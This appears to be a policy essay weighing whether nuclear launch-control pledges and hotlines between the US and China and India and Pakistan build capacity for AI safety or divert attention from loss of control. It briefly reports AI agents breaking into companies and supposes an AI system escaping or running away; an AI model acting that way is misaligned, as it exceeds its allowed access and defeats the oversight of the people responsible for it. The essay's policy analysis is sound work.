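Some people value nuclear agreements on AI more for what governments learn to do through them than for what they prohibit. The example of the United States and China seems to support this view. The Lima sentence appeared in the same paragraph as a promise to improve AI safety, and within two years the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for incidents of any kind. ABC News reports that in September Xi went beyond nuclear weapons and said AI's development must always remain under human control.

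Nuclear experts also have skills that AI safety needs. They have spent decades learning from near misses and designing procedures in which no single person or faulty sensor can cause a launch. The participants in Istanbul wanted a joint working group modelled on the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials handled questions about compliance with their arms agreements. Indian and Pakistani members who had already agreed on what "human control" of a missile means could discuss a runaway AI agent much sooner than strangers could, and that relationship is very hard to build during an emergency.

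The American and Chinese example is weaker than it looks, though. A different American president made the agreements of 2026, and the incident channel came only in September, after AI agents had broken into companies over the summer. Fear of more incidents explains that channel at least as well as the Lima sentence does. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a competitive asset makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

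The opposite argument is that nuclear pledges make it easier to neglect loss of control. A leader can sign one without changing anything and then claim progress on AI safety, much as Sullivan did after Lima. The public hears that humans are in control and may assume that the assurance covers AI companies too. Defence ministries and disarmament diplomats then take over the subject, but they have no authority over those companies and know little about how they test models. Experts also have limited time. Sahar Khan writes that the danger in South Asia lies "not in malevolent machines but in accelerated miscalculation". If officials agree with her, they will spend their few meetings on drones and air defences.

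Her priorities are reasonable for two countries that fought each other in 2025, and a drone channel could prevent a war whatever happens in AI laboratories. The charge of diversion also assumes that officials would otherwise be working on runaway AI. This is doubtful for India and Pakistan, because their official talks were frozen when the experts met in Istanbul, and the nuclear experts there would not have studied frontier models instead. The charge is more convincing at the UN, where a pledge on launch authority and a rule on frontier models compete for the same ministers' attention.

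The two arguments apply to different agreements. Officials learn almost nothing from a one-sentence pledge, and it is easy to mistake for a safety policy. A hotline gives them practice in sharing embarrassing facts quickly, which they would also need to do if an AI system escaped. To use it for that purpose, India and Pakistan would have to agree when they set it up that an "incident" includes something neither government did.
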